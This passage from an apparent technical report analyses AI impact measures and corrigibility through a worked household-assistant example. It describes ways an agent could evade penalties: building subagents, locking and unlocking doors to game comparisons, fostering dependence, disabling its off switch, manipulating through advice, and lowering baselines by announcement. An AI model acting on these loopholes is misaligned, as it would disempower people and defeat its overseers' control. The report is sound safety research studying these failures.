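One reply is that the robot is technically consistent if the block is part of the environment. The state then includes whether the robot can move south, and the penalty becomes an ordinary reward that depends on states. But this only restates the complaint, since nobody wants the reward to depend on whether the robot has restricted its own actions. Armstrong accepts that the two descriptions are nearly equivalent.

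He also concludes that the incentive comes from the measure rather than the stepwise baseline. The measure is based on what the agent would achieve if it chose its actions as well as possible, so it depends on which actions are available. Agents with the starting-state or initial inaction baseline can have a similar incentive. Another reply is that the problem is real, but self-restriction is sometimes welcome, as when an agent gains only the narrow ability its task needs instead of power in general.

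Most of this doesn't apply to a measure of the resident's power. Her empowerment depends on the actions available to her, so an assistant that limits its own options doesn't change her empowerment unless she relies on its help.

The incentive to manipulate the comparison does carry over. Suppose the assistant keeps its tools in a locked storeroom. Each time it unlocks the door, the resident can reach nine places instead of eight, a gain that a one-sided loss does not count. Each time it locks the door again, she loses $\log_2(9/8) \approx 0.17$ bits compared with a no-op. Ten trips add up to 1.7 bits, although she has the same eight rooms as before. The assistant can avoid this loss by blocking her way into the storeroom before it first unlocks the door. More generally, the stepwise baseline discourages an assistant from lending anything, because lending does not reduce the measured loss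 and taking the thing back increases it.

### A second machine

An agent can also avoid a stepwise penalty by building another agent, or *subagent*, to do its work. Once the subagent is running, it carries on even if its maker does nothing. Its later actions therefore occur in both the actual outcome and the baseline, so the penalty does not count them.

The natural defence is to penalize the creation itself, using rollouts that show what the subagent will do later. Armstrong, in a comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, raises two objections to a proposal of this kind. First, it requires a general definition of a subagent, which he regards as an unsolved and perhaps unsolvable problem. Second, the penalty for creating the subagent has to be larger than what the agent would incur without one, since the agent incurs no further penalty once the subagent exists.

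The definition matters less when the penalty is based on the resident's empowerment, since she loses her rooms whichever machine bars them. But the stepwise baseline can still fail to penalize the assistant. At the step when the machine bars the rooms, it would have done so even if the assistant had done nothing, so the measured loss for that step is 0.

The whole loss therefore has to appear in the rollout from the step when the assistant builds the machine. If the machine acts nine steps later, the rollout records a loss of $0.9^9 \approx 0.39$ bits, and if the machine waits for 50 steps, the rollout records only 0.005 bits. If the rollout fails to predict what the machine is built to do, it records no loss. With the initial inaction baseline, the assistant would incur a loss of 1 bit at every step for as long as the rooms stayed barred, because in that baseline it never built the machine.

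### A low-impact term for corrigible assistants

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses an attainable-utility term as one part of a larger design. The aim is a *corrigible* assistant, one that accepts correction and shutdown. It maximizes a weighted sum of five quantities: deference to the human, access to the off switch, truthfulness, low impact and success at the task. The weights are set so that the safety terms outrank the task. The low-impact term is

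$$U_4 = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \big|\mathbb{E}_{b_\varnothing}[u_i] - \mathbb{E}_{b'}[u_i]\big|$$

Each $u_i$ is an auxiliary quantity between 0 and 1. The assistant can't see the whole state, so it works with beliefs, which are probabilities over possible states. Here $b'$ is the belief it predicts after its move, and $b_\varnothing$ is the belief if it does nothing.

The baseline implied by $b_\varnothing$ differs between versions of the paper. In the 2025 version, inaction leaves the world exactly as it is, so the assistant compares the result of its move with the current state. If the resident closes four rooms while the assistant waits, the change counts against the assistant. In the version Nayebi published in 2026, the human and the surroundings carry on for one step while the assistant does nothing. This is a true stepwise inaction baseline, which removes the resident's own decision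 from the penalty.

Several of the auxiliary quantities in the 2026 version concern control over the assistant, such as whether the off switch works and how likely it is that somebody can use it within a given number of steps. A count of rooms leaves this control out. A designer could add the resident's empowerment to the auxiliary quantities, divided by its maximum to keep it between 0 and 1. But the term compares beliefs only one step ahead, so stacking the boxes would still score 0 unless the empowerment measure looked further. Because the term uses the absolute difference, it would also penalize the assistant for giving the resident new options.

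For gradual losses, Nayebi adds a "control meter" that runs from 0 to 1 and rises as humans lose control. A corrigible assistant may not choose any move that raises the expected meter reading more than a no-op would. This amounts to a per-step tolerance of zero, which prevents the slow accumulation that a tolerance of 0.1 bits allows. The paper also proves a bound on the chance that the meter ever exceeds a level $\lambda$ within $T$ rounds, provided the assistant obeys the other rules:

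$$\Pr\big(\max_{t<T} L_t > \lambda\big) \le e^{-\lambda^2/(2T)}$$

The bound is very weak. For 30 rounds and a level of 0.9, it guarantees only that the probability is at most about 98.7%.

The same framework treats creating another agent as an explicit action and requires every new agent to inherit the five quantities. This closes the subagent loophole inside the model, where the designer has labelled the action in advance, but it doesn't answer Armstrong's objection about a world in which nobody has labelled it. Nayebi also proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent that an attacker might have modified, whether it will ever break the rules. Checking an agent's behaviour over a limited number of steps remains feasible, but an agent built to wait could break the rules after the check ends.

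## The world without the AI as baseline

Even when an assistant does nothing, the resident knows it is in the house. She may wait for its help, put off buying something she expects it to make unnecessary, or stop practising a skill. Both inaction baselines keep the idle assistant in the simulated world, while the no-AI baseline removes it.

Suppose four of the resident's eight rooms are upstairs and she can't climb the stairs alone. Without an assistant, she would have bought a stairlift and been able to reach all eight rooms, which is 3 bits. Because she has an assistant, she doesn't buy the stairlift. If the assistant then stands idle, she can reach only the four ground-floor rooms, or 2 bits, until she gives up waiting for it. The initial inaction baseline is 2 bits and the no-AI baseline is 3 bits.

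An assistant that does nothing matches the initial inaction baseline, but here it falls 1 bit short of the no-AI baseline. A limit of half a bit on the loss would forbid even doing nothing. A penalty would give the assistant a reason to act, and it might help her upstairs or stop her from closing a room on the ground floor. The loss is real, but the person who decided to install the assistant caused it. The no-AI baseline therefore seems better suited to deciding whether to deploy an assistant than to judging its individual actions.

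If the resident would behave the same way beside an idle assistant as in a house without one, the no-AI baseline gives the same losses in the four cases as the simulated no-op policy, and it also lets the assistant undo its own rescue.

### An event that keeps the AI off

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) defined this baseline formally. They wanted an AI with a simple goal, such as making paperclips, to make a few more paperclips and otherwise leave the world much as it would have been. Their AI therefore subtracts a penalty for the difference between two probability distributions over possible worlds, one given that somebody successfully turned it on and one given that nobody did.

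To compute the second distribution, the AI needs some chance of having stayed off. The probability of an outcome $A$ given that the AI is off is

$$P(A \mid \neg X) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } \neg X)}{P(\neg X)}$$

where $X$ is the event that turns the AI on and $\neg X$ is its failure to occur. If activation were certain, this would mean dividing by zero. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest sending the "on" signal along a wire that passes through something noisy, such as an unstable gas, with a tiny chance of blocking it. The chance can be as small as the designers like, because a conditional probability doesn't depend on how likely the condition is. They can be almost sure of getting a working AI and still have a well-defined world without it.

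For the resident's empowerment, the same comparison gives

$$\text{loss}_t = \max\big(\mathbb{E}[E(s_t) \mid \neg X] - \mathbb{E}[E(s_t) \mid X],\, 0\big)$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over possible worlds.

The blocking event has to be unrelated to everything else that matters. Suppose the signal usually fails because of a power cut, and a power cut also jams the electric locks and leaves the resident with two rooms. The locks are then jammed in most worlds where the assistant stays off, so the baseline is close to 1 bit, even though the assistant's absence didn't cause the jam. Armstrong and Levinstein note that a designer interested in causes might prefer a counterfactual comparison, which asks what would have happened if the signal had failed and everything else had been the same. They use conditional probability because it's simpler.

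They also propose putting the AI in a sealed box. Unusually, the box is only meant to stop people from seeing whether the AI is running, while the penalty is supposed to restrain it. If nobody can tell whether it is running, its mere existence changes nothing, so every visible effect comes from its decisions. The stairlift problem would then disappear, because the resident couldn't rely on a machine that might be off. But a household assistant is useful only if the resident knows it's there.

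Even a boxed AI eventually has to tell people something, and a coherent message is strong evidence that the AI is on. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore leave the message's effects out of the comparison. A second system produces a random message when the AI is off, and the penalty compares only worlds that contain the same message. For the resident who closes four rooms on the assistant's advice, the measured loss falls from 1 bit to 0, because she hears the same advice and closes the rooms in both worlds. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the method only blocks the AI's other ways of exerting influence and doesn't make the message safe.

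### When the assistant fails to start

If the signal fails, people will notice and respond. They may try again, and then the world "without" the assistant soon contains it. If a new assistant arrives in that world the next morning and bars four of the resident's rooms, the actual assistant can bar the same four with no measured loss after the first day.

People might also react strangely to an event they thought practically impossible. *humans get different counterfactuals*, which Armstrong and Levinstein cite for this problem, describes a way to avoid both reactions. The signal has to pass two stages. The first lets it through 99% of the time, and the second almost always, with a failure probability of $\varepsilon$. People can't tell which stage blocked the signal, but the AI's baseline uses only failures at the second stage. When the AI doesn't start, people conclude that the first stage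 was responsible with probability

$$P(\text{first stage} \mid \text{failure}) \approx 1 - 100\varepsilon$$

which is 99.99% if $\varepsilon$ is one in a million. They treat the failure as an ordinary one-in-a-hundred event. Because such an event is worth preparing for, they can commit in advance to leaving the AI off. The resident might keep her stairlift order open, for example.

The drawback is that about one start in a hundred actually fails, and the people involved then have to keep their commitment. The method also stops the AI from assuming a convenient response. The AI still has to predict how people who had planned for its absence would live.

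### No worse off for any goal

Armstrong and Levinstein consider several ways to measure the difference between the two worlds. In one of them, the designer collects a large set $\mathcal{U}$ of utility functions, ideally including everything people may care about, and checks whether turning the AI on changes the expected value of any of them. In its simplest form, the penalty is

$$R = \max_{u \in \mathcal{U}} \big|\mathbb{E}[u \mid X] - \mathbb{E}[u \mid \neg X]\big|$$

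This measures what is likely to happen, whereas empowerment concerns what a person could bring about. In 2020 Turner proposed a condition, *non-obstruction*, that makes the comparison in terms of what she could bring about. An AI is non-obstructive for a set of goals $\mathcal{G}$ if turning it on leaves the person able to do at least as well at every one of them:

$$V_g^{\text{pol}(g)}(\text{on} \mid \pi) \ge V_g^{\text{pol}(g)}(\text{off} \mid \pi) \quad \text{for every } g \in \mathcal{G}$$

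Here $\pi$ is the AI's policy, and $\text{pol}(g)$ is what the person would do if $g$ were her goal. $V$ is how well she would then achieve $g$. Turner allows a very small shortfall, to avoid trivial violations, and measures success over a reasonable period, such as a year.

He illustrates the condition with a small game. If the AI stays off, the human chooses between doughnuts and dogs. If she turns it on, the AI chooses from pancakes, doughnuts and dogs. An AI that always chooses pancakes obstructs anybody who prefers either of the others. One that always chooses doughnuts obstructs people who prefer dogs to doughnuts, and one that always chooses dogs obstructs people with the opposite preference. The AI has to follow the same policy whatever the human's goal is, because it doesn't know the goal, but her own behaviour depends on it. The practical way to avoid obstructing many different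 goals is therefore to leave some of the choice to her.

Non-obstruction is stricter than a limit on one empowerment number. An assistant that bars four of the resident's eight rooms and builds her twelve sheds raises her empowerment by 1 bit, but it has obstructed her if her possible goals include sleeping in one of the barred rooms. If the set of possible goals includes one for each of the eight rooms, a non-obstructive assistant must leave her at least 3 bits. Turner, who describes power as a person's average ability to achieve goals, makes the related point that a non-obstructive AI can't lower that average, however one weights the goals in the set.

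The off switch is a less obvious example. Suppose that being in a room counts as a different outcome depending on whether the assistant is on or off. If the assistant disables its switch, the resident is left with 3 bits. She would also have 3 bits in the no-AI world, where the assistant is always off, so a limit in bits shows no loss. Non-obstruction does show a loss if the set of goals includes ones such as having the kitchen to herself this evening. Turner excludes only goals that any AI would violate, such as the goal that nobody ever activates an AI.

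The condition can also be looser than a limit in bits. If the assistant fills a broom cupboard with boxes, the resident can reach seven places instead of eight and loses 0.19 bits. But if nothing in the set depends on the cupboard, the assistant has obstructed nothing. Somebody has to choose what belongs in the set, just as somebody has to choose the weights on rooms and sheds.

Non-obstruction also treats advice differently from a measure of potential empowerment, because it uses what the person would actually do. Turner gives the example of somebody who asks an AI which shoes to buy and ends up with blue ones whatever her preferences were, which he regards as a probable sign of manipulation. Similarly, the assistant's advice obstructed the resident if she would have closed the four rooms because of it even when she wanted to go on using them. If she would have ignored the advice in that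 case, it obstructed nothing, even though she in fact closed the rooms because of it. In both cases, potential empowerment shows no loss and the prediction of her actual behaviour shows a loss of 1 bit.

### The better plan that the AI may not mention

Joe Collman objected that non-obstruction, which bans making any goal harder to achieve, also rules out good trades. An AI might have to choose between a gain of 1 on a single goal with no change to the others, and a loss of 1 on that goal with a gain of 10 on all the others. Non-obstruction requires it to choose the first option.

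In Collman's most telling example, people are following a plan without yet knowing which of two goals they will turn out to have. The plan is the best possible for goal Q but achieves only 40% of what is possible for goal P. The AI knows another plan that achieves 99% of what is possible for Q and much more for P, say 90%. If both goals are equally likely, switching plans raises the average from 70% to 94.5%. But a strictly non-obstructive AI can't mention the new plan, because people would adopt it and then do slightly worse if their goal turned out to be Q.

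Collman suggested comparing the AI's effect with what people could achieve if it were off and they also knew everything it knows. People with that knowledge would already have switched to the better plan, so the AI could no longer preserve the baseline by staying silent. This baseline is much more demanding. Besides not taking options away, the AI must tell people about options they didn't know they had. Suppose the assistant knows about a hidden door that leads to eight more rooms. A resident who shared its knowledge could reach 16 rooms with the assistant off, so her baseline is 4 bits. If the assistant says nothing, it counts as causing a loss of 1 bit.

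The comparison can hide harm if a designer instead assumes well-informed people on both sides. If the assistant puts a code lock on four rooms, a resident who knew everything the assistant knows could open them, but the real resident can't. Collman made the general point that an AI that overestimates how well people pursue their goals can take actions that turn out arbitrarily badly for them.

Turner replied that he proposes non-obstruction as a way to understand why people want to be able to correct an AI, not as a rule for how an AI should choose its policy. He compared it to Kepler's laws, which describe how planets move but aren't a method for getting to the moon. The two still agreed that strict non-obstruction was a problem, and Turner suggested allowing a small margin. If the AI only had to preserve 98% of what people could otherwise attain for each goal, it could mention the better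 plan.

The reply answers the objection to Turner's concept, but it doesn't help a designer who wants a rule against disempowerment, because such a rule constrains what the assistant may choose. A limit in bits has the advantage of allowing the assistant to tell the resident about another plan, since this doesn't take away any of her options and so leaves her potential empowerment unchanged.

### What obedience guarantees

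Non-obstruction depends on how people would fare for every goal in a large set, which nobody can compute for a real person. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) connects it to two properties of an interaction in which the AI acts, the human decides whether to request shutdown, and the AI responds. The paper's example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking as long as possible. It could talk a user out of leaving, or open a new chat window when she tries to leave.

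The two properties are:

- *Obedience*: the AI shuts down, together with any other agents it has created, whenever the human asks.
- *Vigilance*: the human asks for shutdown whenever, given what she knows, letting the AI continue would leave her worse off on average than shutting it down. She may also ask when there is no need.

Carey and Everitt call an AI non-obstructive if the human does at least as well with the AI's policy as with shutdown, even when her values change and her behaviour changes with them. They consider only changes that preserve vigilance, which excludes, for example, a change in preferences that makes her stop paying attention. Under that restriction, they prove that an AI is non-obstructive if and only if it is obedient and ensures that the human is vigilant.

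If continuing would be worse than shutdown, a vigilant human asks for shutdown and an obedient AI complies, so she never does worse on average than if it had shut down. To prove the converse, suppose the AI would disobey in some situation, or the human would fail to ask for shutdown when she should. One can then construct a set of values for which that failure is so bad that somebody with those values would have been better off shutting the AI down. This works even if the failure is rare, so both properties have to hold without exception.

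The theorem gives a reason to prefer an assistant that obeys over one that guesses correctly what the user wants. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates the user's request and then does the opposite, but still shuts down when she would want it to. This suits a user who cares only about whether the conversation continues. A user who only wants the chatbot to obey her gets an expected utility of −1, compared with 0 for shutdown.

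But Carey and Everitt's comparison differs slightly from the no-AI baseline, because they compare keeping the AI running with shutting it down *after* it has acted. By then it may have made itself indispensable, and a vigilant person needn't request shutdown if she can no longer manage without the AI. They therefore add a third condition, *caution*, which requires that shutting the AI down would leave the human with an expected utility of at least zero, where zero is whatever level the designer regards as neutral.

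A designer could set zero utility at the level the human would have had if the AI had never existed. Carey and Everitt prove that an AI that meets all three conditions gives her an expected utility of at least zero, so she would do at least as well on average as she would have without the AI. But vigilance and caution both depend on her true utility function, and Carey and Everitt point out that a designer who knew that function could simply build an AI to maximise it. They suggest that attainable utility preservation might help with caution without this knowledge, but the designer would then have to choose between the earlier baselines again.

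### The resident without her keys

An example invented for this report shows how much the choice matters once somebody depends on an assistant. Each of the eight rooms in the resident's house has a lock. She used to carry her keys, but the assistant has opened the doors for her for so long that she stopped, and she no longer knows where the keys are. If the assistant goes idle, she can reach only the room she is in, which gives her 0 bits of empowerment. If it had never come, she would still carry her keys and could reach all eight rooms, which is 3 bits. The assistant then starts opening only four of the doors, so she has 2 bits.

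| Comparison | What she would have instead | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction | 1 room, 0 bits | gain of 2 bits |
| Shutting the assistant down now | 1 room, 0 bits | gain of 2 bits |
| Starting state | 8 rooms, 3 bits | loss of 1 bit |
| Initial inaction | 8 rooms, 3 bits | loss of 1 bit |
| No AI | 8 rooms, 3 bits | loss of 1 bit |

The stepwise baseline treats the resident's dependence as a fact about the house, not as the assistant's responsibility. The assistant could cut the number of doors to two and still show a gain of 1 bit. Obedience and vigilance don't protect her either, because she has good reason not to ask the assistant to shut down, even though it would comply.

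The last three rows agree only because she still had her keys when the assistant arrived. Suppose instead that she gave them away a week earlier because the seller promised that the assistant would open every door. She could reach only one room on the day it started, so the starting-state baseline is 0 bits. If the assistant had stood idle, she would have stayed in that room until somebody cut new keys, so the initial inaction baseline is also 0 bits at first. Both baselines show a gain of 2 bits. Only the no-AI baseline still shows a loss, because she would have kept her keys if the assistant had never existed.

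Yet the no-AI baseline can also miss a loss. As long as the assistant opens all eight doors, she has 3 bits in both worlds, so the baseline shows no loss while she forgets where her keys are. Caution would detect the problem earlier because it accounts for what happens after shutdown. If the neutral level is 3 bits, then even on a day when every door opens, shutting the assistant down would leave her 3 bits short.

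How serious that is depends on how quickly she could recover. Suppose a locksmith could restore all eight rooms five steps after a shutdown. With a discount of 0.9 per step, her rollout value would be $3 \times 0.9^5 \approx 1.77$ bits, about 1.23 bits less than in the no-AI world. The assistant could reduce this shortfall almost to zero by keeping a set of keys on a hook beside her.

### What would have taken its place

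The comparison needs a time span. Turner suggested a year in his definition, but in answer to a worry about people restarting the AI, he suggested imagining what they would do by themselves in a month or so. Using a month avoids many guesses about how the world would have developed, but dependence often takes longer to form. If the resident stops carrying her keys after half a year, a comparison of only the first month won't show the problem. Extending it to ten years would show her dependence, but would also require predicting where she would have lived without the AI.

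It also isn't obvious what else to remove along with the assistant. If the resident hadn't bought this one, she might have bought a rival that opened all eight rooms and eight more. Her baseline would then be 4 bits, and an assistant that merely left her with her own eight rooms would show a loss of 1 bit, because it is being compared with the rival. A bad rival has the opposite effect. Turner considered a case in which people who leave one AI off turn on another that destroys the world, so almost anything the first AI does looks harmless. He called that a silly baseline. Collman had already pointed out, in answer to another reader, that a world without *this* system is at least simple to define, while a world without any powerful system is not, since people might become very powerful by improving themselves.

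This baseline can also miss a loss that more than one assistant would have caused. Suppose two machines in the house each bar the same four rooms, and either would have done so alone. Without the first, the second would still have barred them, so the first causes no measured loss, and the same holds for the second. The resident has lost 1 bit, but neither machine is penalised. Armstrong and Levinstein recognise that many low-impact AIs could together have a large impact, and suggest making each one indifferent to whether the others exist, which they call a patch for one particular problem. If each machine is compared with a house in which neither is running, both have a measured loss of 1 bit.

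The no-AI baseline can depend on whether the designer removes one assistant or all of them. A household without an assistant can still call a locksmith to open a locked door, as long as locksmiths are still in business. But if every household in town has had an assistant for years, the locksmiths may have closed, and a resident without one would be worse off than she was before assistants arrived.

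This baseline is hardest to use when the AI could prevent a disaster. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an asteroid heading for Earth. Their penalty counts any large change from the world without the AI, so a single low-impact AI would refuse to aim the laser that could deflect the asteroid. They propose using two AIs, one to supply the laser's horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical. Each considers only worlds in which the other is off. In those worlds the laser misses anyway, so giving the correct coordinate changes very little. Both AIs therefore give their coordinates, and the laser deflects the asteroid. This fails if the AIs are robots that can see each other working.

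A one-sided loss doesn't need this arrangement, because it never penalizes the rescue, but it can miss harm done afterwards. Suppose a fire would have trapped the resident in one room for good, and the assistant puts it out. Her no-AI baseline is now 0 bits for as long as the comparison lasts, so the assistant could lock seven of her eight rooms without any measured loss. Non-obstruction protects only what she could still have done in that one room. Turner acknowledged that in the extreme case, where people are already doomed without the AI, the AI counts as non-obstructive even if it kills them.

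A designer could reply by comparing the resident's situation with a world that has neither the assistant nor the fire. That protects her eight rooms, but the baseline no longer predicts what would have happened without the assistant, and the designer has to decide which misfortunes to remove. If the designer removes every misfortune, the assistant is at fault whenever it fails to prevent one, just as it is under the starting-state baseline.

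## Reference policies other than doing nothing

Doing nothing is a poor baseline when it is dangerous, as when an assistant is halfway up the stairs carrying the resident. For some systems, it is also unclear what doing nothing means. A thermostat that does nothing could hold its last setting or let the heating go off. Even when doing nothing is safe and well defined, it may not be what people expect. A resident who comes home to find that her assistant hasn't moved all day will assume it is broken.

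A designer can instead compare the assistant with one that does something, by putting a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in place of the no-op:

$$\text{loss}_t = \max\big(\mathbb{E}[E(s_t^{\text{ref}})] - E(s_t),\, 0\big)$$

Here $s_t^{\text{ref}}$ is the state the house would be in if the assistant had followed $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the average is over chance events and any randomness in the policy. The designer still has to decide whether the reference policy runs from the start or replaces only the last action. Even with a better reference policy, a long simulation from the start still drifts, and replacing only the last action still gives the assistant no reason to clear up boxes it has already stacked.

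### A default for each task

The most direct option is a safe default written for the task, such as following the road when driving. For an assistant carrying the resident upstairs, the default could be to set her down at the top and leave every door as it was. If the assistant locks six of her eight rooms on the way, she loses 2 bits relative to this default, whereas the same conduct counted as a gain of 1 bit when the baseline was letting go of her.

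Somebody has to write such a default for every task and foresee the circumstances. If a fire breaks out upstairs, an assistant following this default carries the resident into it, so almost anything else it could do looks like a gain. Krakovna has defended plain inaction for a related reason. Specifying what *should* happen usually requires human input about the particular environment, and impact measures generally try to do without that input.

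### Normal and expected conduct

Turner has suggested training a "dumber" policy to represent what normally happens and using it at each step in place of the no-op. The agent would then be improving on ordinary behavior instead of on doing nothing.

Using an ordinary assistant's policy as the baseline avoids writing a default by hand, but it makes that assistant's faults part of the standard. If the ordinary assistant parks a vacuum cleaner in the corridor every afternoon and cuts off four rooms, a more capable assistant can do the same without any measured loss. The baseline can also get worse over time. Suppose a manufacturer compares each year's model with the previous one, and each leaves the resident 0.3 bits worse off. After ten models, a resident who started with 3 bits of empowerment has none left, though no single comparison shows a loss of more than 0.3 bits.

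Another candidate is what the person expected the agent to do. Rohin Shah raised it in a discussion with Krakovna about how other drivers affect us. People don't judge other drivers by comparing them with drivers who do nothing. If doing nothing begins at this moment, the comparison is with a driver asleep at the wheel. If it begins at the start, the other drivers never left their garages, and we should feel their impact whenever we can't drive at 120 miles an hour.

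Krakovna replied that expected behaviour is also a counterfactual, and that it requires a lot of information from the person. Expected behaviour may not be well defined, because people who are surprised by something often also think they should have expected it. Shah agreed that there was no clear way to code his baseline. He meant it to describe what feels like an impact to people, and he took the difficulties as a sign that there may be no natural baseline.

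An expectation baseline does catch one loss that most of the earlier baselines miss. The resident who gave away her keys did so because the seller promised that the assistant would open all eight doors, so she expected to have 3 bits. If it opens only four, she has lost 1 bit relative to that expectation, whereas the starting-state and initial inaction baselines both showed a gain.

But after a few months with four doors, she comes to expect four, and the measured loss disappears. The assistant could also deliberately lower the baseline by announcing each morning which rooms it plans to lock.

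### A default level in place of a default action

Instead of choosing a default behaviour, a designer can choose a default for how well off the person should be. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, define harm this way. An action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

- The outcome is worse for her than a *default utility*.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

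The first condition separates harming people from failing to benefit them. In one of the paper's examples, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but he had no claim to them, so the default is that he has none and Batman does no harm. If Robin is Batman's caddy and has received new clubs every season, the default is that he gets them, and Batman harms him by keeping them. Beckers and colleagues give no general recipe for choosing the default. They see an advantage in letting people who disagree about harm trace their disagreement to the defaults they chose.

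A companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), turns the definition into an amount. When an action has caused the outcome, its harm is

$$\max\big(0,\; \min(d,\, u') - u\big)$$

where $u$ is the person's utility, $u'$ is her utility under the alternative, and $d$ is the default. If several alternatives qualify, the largest result counts. Where a 20% tip is customary, the default is 0.2, so a customer who leaves nothing does a harm of 0.2, even if he could have left much more.

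Neither paper is about empowerment, but bits can take the place of utility. With a default of 3 bits, the house gives these results:

| What the assistant does | Her bits | Her bits under the alternative | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacks boxes that block four rooms | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Doesn't build eight garden sheds | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Puts out a fire, then locks seven rooms | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Bars eight of the 16 places she can reach | 3 | 4 | 0 |
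| Lets her close four rooms herself | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The definition handles the fire case better than the no-AI baseline, which showed no loss because the fire would have trapped her anyway. It can also assign responsibility when one machine bars four rooms that a second would have barred a step later, where the no-AI baseline again shows no loss. Beckers and colleagues use a definition of causation that can hold other facts at their actual values. The second machine actually barred nothing, so if we hold that fixed and remove the first machine, the rooms stay open. The first machine therefore caused the loss.

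The problem of interference returns in the last row. Failing to act can be a cause under this definition, so an assistant that lets the resident close her own rooms counts as harming her by 1 bit. Since the default may depend on context, the designer can avoid this by lowering it to 2 bits once the resident has decided to close the rooms. But the designer then has to judge which of the resident's decisions should lower the default.

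*Counterfactual harm* (2022), by Richens, Beard and Thompson, objects to cases like the fourth row, because nothing counts as harm while the person is at or above the default utility. In its example, Alice robs Bob of an amount $K$, but other effects of the robbery offset the loss, so his utility is 1 whether or not she robs him. With a default utility of 1, the robbery does no harm. The harm is $K$ if the baseline is instead a default action, in which Alice takes nothing, and the calculation includes only the direct effect of the robbery.

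Beckers and colleagues object to default actions with the example of a doctor who follows clinical guidelines and whose patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. If following the guidelines is the default action, the doctor counts as having done no harm. The same problem applies to any reference policy, because an assistant that behaves exactly as the reference does can't cause a loss relative to it. If we choose "a standard assistant" as the reference, we therefore assume that the standard assistant is harmless without examining it.

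How an action is classified depends on the available alternatives as well as the default. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that finds a stationary car ahead and steers into a safety fence, injuring its driver, Bob, whose utility falls from 1 to 0.5. If it had done nothing, the collision would have reduced his utility to 0. If steering and doing nothing are the only options, the car harmed Bob, but it did not do what they call *strict harm*, because the alternative was worse. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and that he would have avoided both the stationary car and the fence. With that third option in the model, the harm is strict. A manufacturer could therefore avoid a finding of strict harm by building a car with fewer options.

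### Comparing two trained assistants

Yang and colleagues carried out the most direct experiment on human-style empowerment loss with an active reference, although their humans are simulated. They study an assistant that helps one person, the *user*, in a place she shares with a *bystander*. They first add up the bystander's empowerment over a run:

$$J_B^E(\pi_A) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t E_B^H(S_t;\, \pi_A)\right]$$

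They then subtract the trained assistant's total from the reference assistant's:

$$D_B = J_B^E(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B^E(\pi_A)$$

A positive $D_B$ counts as disempowerment relative to that reference.

Yang and colleagues' test suite, Disempower-Grid, consists of small gridworlds with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each walk towards a goal square, which moves once they reach it. Yang and colleagues generated 400 random layouts on a 5×5 grid, 100 for each of four levels of assistant capability, and measured empowerment over three steps. They trained some assistants to maximise the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help her reach it. The reference assistant chose its actions uniformly at random.

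| What the assistant can do | Layouts with disempowerment: maximises user's empowerment | Layouts with disempowerment: infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The standard errors are between 2 and 5 percentage points. The two objectives differ significantly only in the last two rows, and the gap is largest when the assistant can freeze people. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise and freezes her to get rid of it. The other assistant computes the user's empowerment assuming that the bystander moves at random, so it has less to gain from stopping her.

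Some of the assistants found cruder methods. One that could only push boxes shoved them towards the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal square for the rest of the run. Another arranged boxes to leave a narrow gap and stood in it.

The rates show that helping one person can disempower another, but not by how much, because the definition counts any positive difference, however small. If the researchers applied no minimum, sampling noise alone would make an assistant with no real effect come out positive in about half the layouts, so the 96% is much more convincing than the 43%.

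Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem about when disempowerment occurs. They call an action a *trade-off action* if it raises the user's expected total empowerment by at least $\delta_U$ and lowers the bystander's by at least $\delta_B$, compared with the reference. Let $\eta$ measure how much more often the trained assistant takes such actions, summed over the states it visits with later steps discounted. Let $\epsilon_{\text{out}}$ be the most the bystander can gain from everything else. The theorem says that the assistant disempowers her if

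$$\eta\,\delta_B > \epsilon_{\text{out}}$$

The idea is simple: losses from trade-off actions outweigh all the gains. The user's gain plays no part in the inequality.

However, the proof seems to count the same loss repeatedly, because the loss in value from each action already includes future losses. Suppose an assistant holds a door shut throughout a long run, so the bystander has 1 bit less at each step than under the reference policy, which leaves it open. With a discount factor of 0.99, she loses 100 bits in total. But the shortfall at each step is also 100 bits, and the discount weights sum to 100, so $\eta\,\delta_B$ is 10,000. The condition could then hold even if the assistant had earlier given her 200 bits, twice what she lost because of the door. It is therefore safer to use the theorem to describe how disempowerment arises than to test for it.

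To remedy this, Yang and colleagues tried an assistant that maximises the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it on 110 other layouts. The assistant devoted to the user had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The user collected significantly less reward.

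### What a random reference adds

Yang and colleagues label their random reference "no assistance", but a random assistant moves boxes, unlike an idle one. This difference matters in one of their layouts, where the bystander starts in a corner, trapped by a box. The user's goal never appears in that corner, so the trained assistant learns to leave the box in place, which Yang and colleagues count as disempowerment by omission.

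They report no comparison with an idle assistant, but the result for the trapped bystander is easy to infer. An idle assistant would also leave the box in place, so the trained assistant's failure to move it would not count as a loss against that baseline. A random assistant that can move any box will sometimes free her by accident, and the trained assistant's conduct counts as a loss only because of those accidents.

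The size of the loss depends on how lucky the reference is. Suppose the resident starts locked in one room, and a random assistant has a 10% chance at each step of unlocking the door, which gives her back all eight rooms for good. With a discount of 0.9, her rollout value is

$$3\left(1 - \frac{1 - 0.9}{1 - 0.9 \times 0.9}\right) \approx 1.42 \text{ bits}$$

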